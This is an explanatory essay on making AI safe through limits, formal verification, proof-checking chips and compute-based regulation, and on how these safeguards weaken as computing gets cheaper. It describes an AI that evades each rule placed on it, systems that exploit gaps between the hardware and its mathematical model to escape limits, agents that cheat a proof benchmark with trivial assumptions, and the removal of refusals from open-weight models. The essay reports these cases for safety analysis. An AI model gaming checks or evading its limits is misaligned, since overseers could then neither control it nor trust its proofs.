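Forbidding whatever a system might do wrong fails to make it safe, because designers can describe the behavior they want much more easily than they can foresee everything they don't want. Omohundro illustrates this with a chess robot that robs people at cash machines to pay for more chess. If its owner adds a penalty to its goal for coming within ten feet of a cash machine, the robot robs people from just outside that distance. If the owner makes stealing wrong, the robot looks for ways to take money that do not count as stealing. If the owner makes taking things by force wrong, it hires someone else to do it.

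He therefore proposes starting with tightly restricted systems. A designer might let a system run only on one particular machine, for a set time and with a fixed amount of energy. An H100 that runs for an hour uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours and performs at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations, whatever the program's goal. However, such a system is less powerful and can't respond creatively to the unexpected.

A system on a fixed computing budget can also do more as software improves. If the computing needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then in five years an hour on that H100 will achieve what takes about 240 hours today. If the designer limits only the energy and lets the system move to newer chips, whose efficiency has grown by 55% a year, the energy used in that hour will achieve what takes the H100 more than 2,000 hours today. To hold a system's abilities constant, the designer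 would have to cut its budget every year.

A limit is useful only if the system can't get around it, so Omohundro wants mathematical proof. In formal verification, the designer describes the hardware and software in exact mathematical terms, states the limit in the same terms and proves that the program can't exceed it. Hardware sometimes fails at random, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, so the proof can only show that a violation is very unlikely.

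The more copies of a system are running, the less likely a violation by each one has to be. Suppose a proof guarantees an average of no more than one violation per billion hours per copy. A single copy would run for over 100,000 years before a violation became likely. But 430,000 copies, about as many as DeepSeek's training chips could run, might together produce nearly four violations a year.

Omohundro also warns against relying on a proof to keep a system within a limit. A system whose goals conflict with the limit has a reason to look for differences between the real hardware and the mathematical description, and to exploit them. He would rather build systems whose goals include obeying the limit. This does not guarantee obedience either, because the system may not be capable enough to find an action that respects the limit.

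He proposes combining a search for good actions with a few built-in actions that provably respect the limits. The simplest built-in action is for the system to switch itself off if anything unexpected happens. That is harmless for a program that checks invoices, but an aircraft's autopilot needs a different fallback, such as holding its course until the pilot takes over.

### Safe-AI Scaffolding

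Limited systems would not be enough in the long run, so Omohundro wants to use them to build better ones. He compares this to building a stone arch, which is stable when complete but can collapse during construction. Ancient builders laid the stones on a wooden form and removed it once the arch could stand by itself. In "Safe-AI Scaffolding", limited systems that have been proven safe serve as the wooden form. They help design somewhat more powerful systems and prove those safe, and the new systems then do the same for their successors.

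The early systems would also help design computers that are easier to describe mathematically, and replace the internet's insecure software. They would model human values and forms of government, so that people could take their time settling hard ethical questions instead of having to answer them before the first system runs. For example, a system told to maximize total happiness might prefer an enormous population that barely survives to a smaller, very happy one.

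The new infrastructure would also have to find dangerous systems, preferably before anyone uses them. Omohundro accepts that this implies pervasive surveillance, which conflicts with freedom. He suggests that intelligent systems might detect a few precisely defined dangers and provably keep everything else private.

The plan depends on every stage being sound. If the people at each stage have a 95% chance of specifying everything that matters, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten stages in a row are all complete is about 60%. The plan also depends on other developers keeping to the limits, because a company that skips them can release a more capable system sooner. Cheap computing allows more companies to try this.

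### Chips that run only proven programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that hardware should enforce safety. AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a proof that they meet a stated specification. The chip would check the proofs and run only programs with valid ones. AI would be allowed to write the program and the proof but not the proof checker, and people would remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

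This division of labor is possible because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A complete checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of code. Finding a proof is harder because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. Trying all 2^40 candidates for a proof takes about a trillion attempts. If the prover can split the problem into two halves with 2^20 candidates each, it needs only about two million. Cheap computing helps with this search, and people can still inspect the checker because it stays small.

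Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs that finally run to be mostly ordinary software, because they consider the inner workings of a neural network too messy to verify. Other AI systems would have to extract what a network has learned and write it as code, which nobody has done for a large language model.

Suppose, for example, that terrorists want AI to design and spread a virus. Under the plan, the design program would reject any molecule without a proof of safety, the data center's chips would not run an uncertified program, and the machine that makes DNA would reject the order. The plan would also keep people from running dangerous open-weight models on their own machines. But every maker of powerful chips would have to take part, and chips already sold would remain outside the system, probably for years.

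According to the paper, proving systems safe is the only way to make AI controllable. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to make the computer behave unsafely, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is true of a mathematical model of a computer, but a real computer can also fail in ways the model leaves out, even when the proof is correct.

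### Proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson bases his criticism on this difference in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers have only rough approximations of the physical world. NASA used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered faults in the program, but not the landing itself or a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

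Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of the body would also have to start from detailed measurements of one. Google researchers who mapped one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take about a million times as much.

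He does not expect AI to remove these obstacles in time, because millions of hours of expert work have not removed them and human-level AI would at first only add more experts. Even with a correct proof, the buyer of a DNA machine would have to inspect it physically and repeatedly to know that it matches the machine the proof describes, with no hidden changes or faulty parts.

A reader of Dickson's article objected that he had attacked an exaggerated version of the proposal. Its supporters want proofs of narrower claims, for instance that a DNA machine can't make certain known pathogens or that nobody can log in to a computer without the right password. Omohundro replied more broadly on the LessWrong copy of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of the specific points but not the conclusion, because he expects both attackers and the AI systems that write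 proofs to become much more powerful.

The narrower claims avoid most of Dickson's objections, but they don't all protect equally well. A rule about passwords covers every possible login, while a list of forbidden pathogens leaves out any that nobody has thought of yet. The rules for the chess robot have the same weakness. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof about the world just shifts the difficulty to showing that the model of the world is accurate. He would rather spend the time examining particular threats directly.

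### Progress in machine-checked proof

Proofs about software, where Dickson's objections are weakest, now take much less effort to produce. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The AI then proved the new version correct, although it had no special training in proving theorems. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

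*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a hard test of a program that had been proved correct in Lean. The programmer removed the theorems and told an AI agent to look for faults. The agent ran the program on about 106 million inputs in 19 hours and found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs. The program crashed when a 156-byte file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, because it tried to reserve that much space.

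The other bug was in Lean's supporting software, which every Lean proof assumes to be correct. To store n bytes, that software reserved n + 24. If n was the largest number the computer could represent, the sum wrapped around to 23, like a car's odometer passing its highest reading. The program then tried to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes, which can let an attacker overwrite other parts of memory.

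Companies have begun to use AI provers on important code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a process for verifying cryptographic programs written in Rust. Software translates the programs into Lean, AI provers write the proofs, and Lean's small checking program accepts or rejects each proof. In *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, Microsoft announced versions of two standard cryptographic methods that were proven correct with the help of AI agents.

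Larger programs are still difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 collections of program files based on real software. The agents had 90 minutes to write the missing code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 collections, and ten were not completed by any agent. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications. Many of those it failed to prove depended on facts about the whole program, which it had to discover and prove first. Newer models may already do better.

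The graders rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's remaining specifications as cheating. For example, an agent can cheat by adding an assumption that makes its theorem trivial, so the benchmark accepts only approved assumptions. Such cheating supports Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI should not write the checker.

A correct proof can also establish very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2025 method of generating verified programs with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, so the verifier had checked only properties such as whether the program always finishes. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separate specification, though this figure slightly overstates the problem because some programs stated a meaningful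 requirement in their own code.

Even a stated requirement can be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program meant to find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a result of zero or more, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. In their own system, which ties every proof to a specification, between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. As proofs become easier to produce, people will have to put more effort into checking the specifications.

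### Safeguards that need computing to stay scarce

Governments and AI companies already use safeguards that don't require proofs. Several work by controlling large amounts of computing power, so they weaken as computing gets cheaper.

Some laws apply only to models whose training took more than a certain amount of computation.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
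| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | January 2027 |

The United States had no comparable federal law in early October 2026. None of the three laws in the table requires a proof of safety.

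Training with 10^25 FLOP takes about 8.3 million hours on H100s running at a third of their peak speed, which costs about $25 million at the November 2026 rent of $2.95 an hour. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed to a third of the previous year's amount, a developer could match the model a year later with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3 and well below the European threshold. If computing per dollar also grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, matching the model after three years would cost about $270,000.

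In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter for finding the models that regulators should examine. A developer can estimate the amount of computing before training begins, outsiders can check it, and models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler agree that the amount is only a rough sign of danger, and they don't want it to decide which precautions a developer must take. They want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures over time. The European Commission can already change its threshold, and it can classify a model below the threshold as a serious risk.

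Their defense works best for new abilities, because these usually appear first in the largest models. It works less well for an ability that is still dangerous once a small company can reproduce it. Lowering the threshold each year would catch these smaller models, but also many harmless ones, and more developers than a regulator could examine.

Export controls limit who can buy advanced chips. In 2023 the United States set a limit for sales to China based on a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a list price of about $1,600, exceeded the limit, so Nvidia made a slower version for China. As chips improve, a fixed limit will eventually cover ordinary home computers, but raising it would let Chinese developers buy chips they could not buy before. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing sales of chips up to about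 the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of normally refusing them.

Better algorithms weaken these controls too. DeepSeek trained its model on chips that Nvidia had modified to meet an earlier export limit. Supporters of the controls can answer that the number of chips still matters after training, because a developer with a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many copies of the same model and has less computing power for experiments. The controls can therefore still slow a country's use of AI even when they fail to stop it from gaining a particular ability.

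Many developers keep their models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet, so the provider can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. This protection ends when someone publishes or steals the model's parameters, or when an open-weight model catches up, usually within about a year. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a model that leaked within a week of Meta sharing it with researchers. In an interview with Singularity Weblog, *Designing AI Infrastructures that Sustain the Human Race*, Omohundro described advanced AI as something a person could write with a PC in a basement. An older model can run on a PC, though training a leading one takes far more computing power.

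Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the delay before a dangerous AI ability spreads is useful, even though it is temporary. Large developers usually discover such an ability first. If they test for it and warn others, governments and companies can use the delay to prepare.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI an extreme danger, wants to keep dangerous AI abilities from appearing at all. In November 2025 it published a draft international agreement, to be led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Countries would also have to register and monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s.

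Sixteen H100 chips running at a third of their peak speed would need nearly six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. But the ban would become harder to enforce each year. Chips with the computing power of sixteen H100s cost about $416,000 in 2025. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, they will cost less than $8,000 in 2035, and inspectors would have to look for them in homes and small offices. Better algorithms would also make smaller training runs more dangerous. MIRI's draft, which no government has adopted, therefore restricts research that brings superintelligence closer, as well as chips. That would slow the trend, but new ideas are harder for inspectors to find than data centers.

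### Safeguards that work when computing is cheap

ARIA has changed its aims because of a similar difficulty. It originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that allows an action only after verifying that it is safe. Ammann reports that by May 2026, timely international agreement had become less likely. ARIA now wants to make society more resistant to harm, beginning with secure software and hardware.

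Some software stays secure however much computing an attacker buys, such as programs that use long encryption keys and programs proven to be free of certain kinds of fault. An attacker who searches an ordinary program a thousand times as hard may well find new faults, but no amount of searching will find a kind of fault that a correct proof rules out in the code it covers. Cheap AI therefore makes proven software more valuable, and it also makes such software less expensive to produce.

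Testing a model before release does not depend on scarce computing either, but testers should allow for computing getting cheaper. A company can't recall an open-weight model the way it can withdraw one that runs on its own machines, and users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. If the computing a dollar buys grows 49% a year, the same money will run the model 3.3 times as long after three years, and in AISI's tests larger budgets led to more successful cyberattacks. To learn what an attacker could do with an open-weight model in three years, testers should therefore test it without its refusals and spend at least 3.3 times what an attacker would spend today.

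Defenders can use the same AI systems as attackers. The agent that attacked the Lean version of zlib worked over a single weekend, and a software company could run a similar search before every release. The company can search its code before attackers do and repair what it finds, but an attacker may need only one fault that the company missed. Repairs protect only the people who install them. If attackers can run last year's best model at home, a hospital that updates its software every two years will be exposed to faults that others have already fixed.
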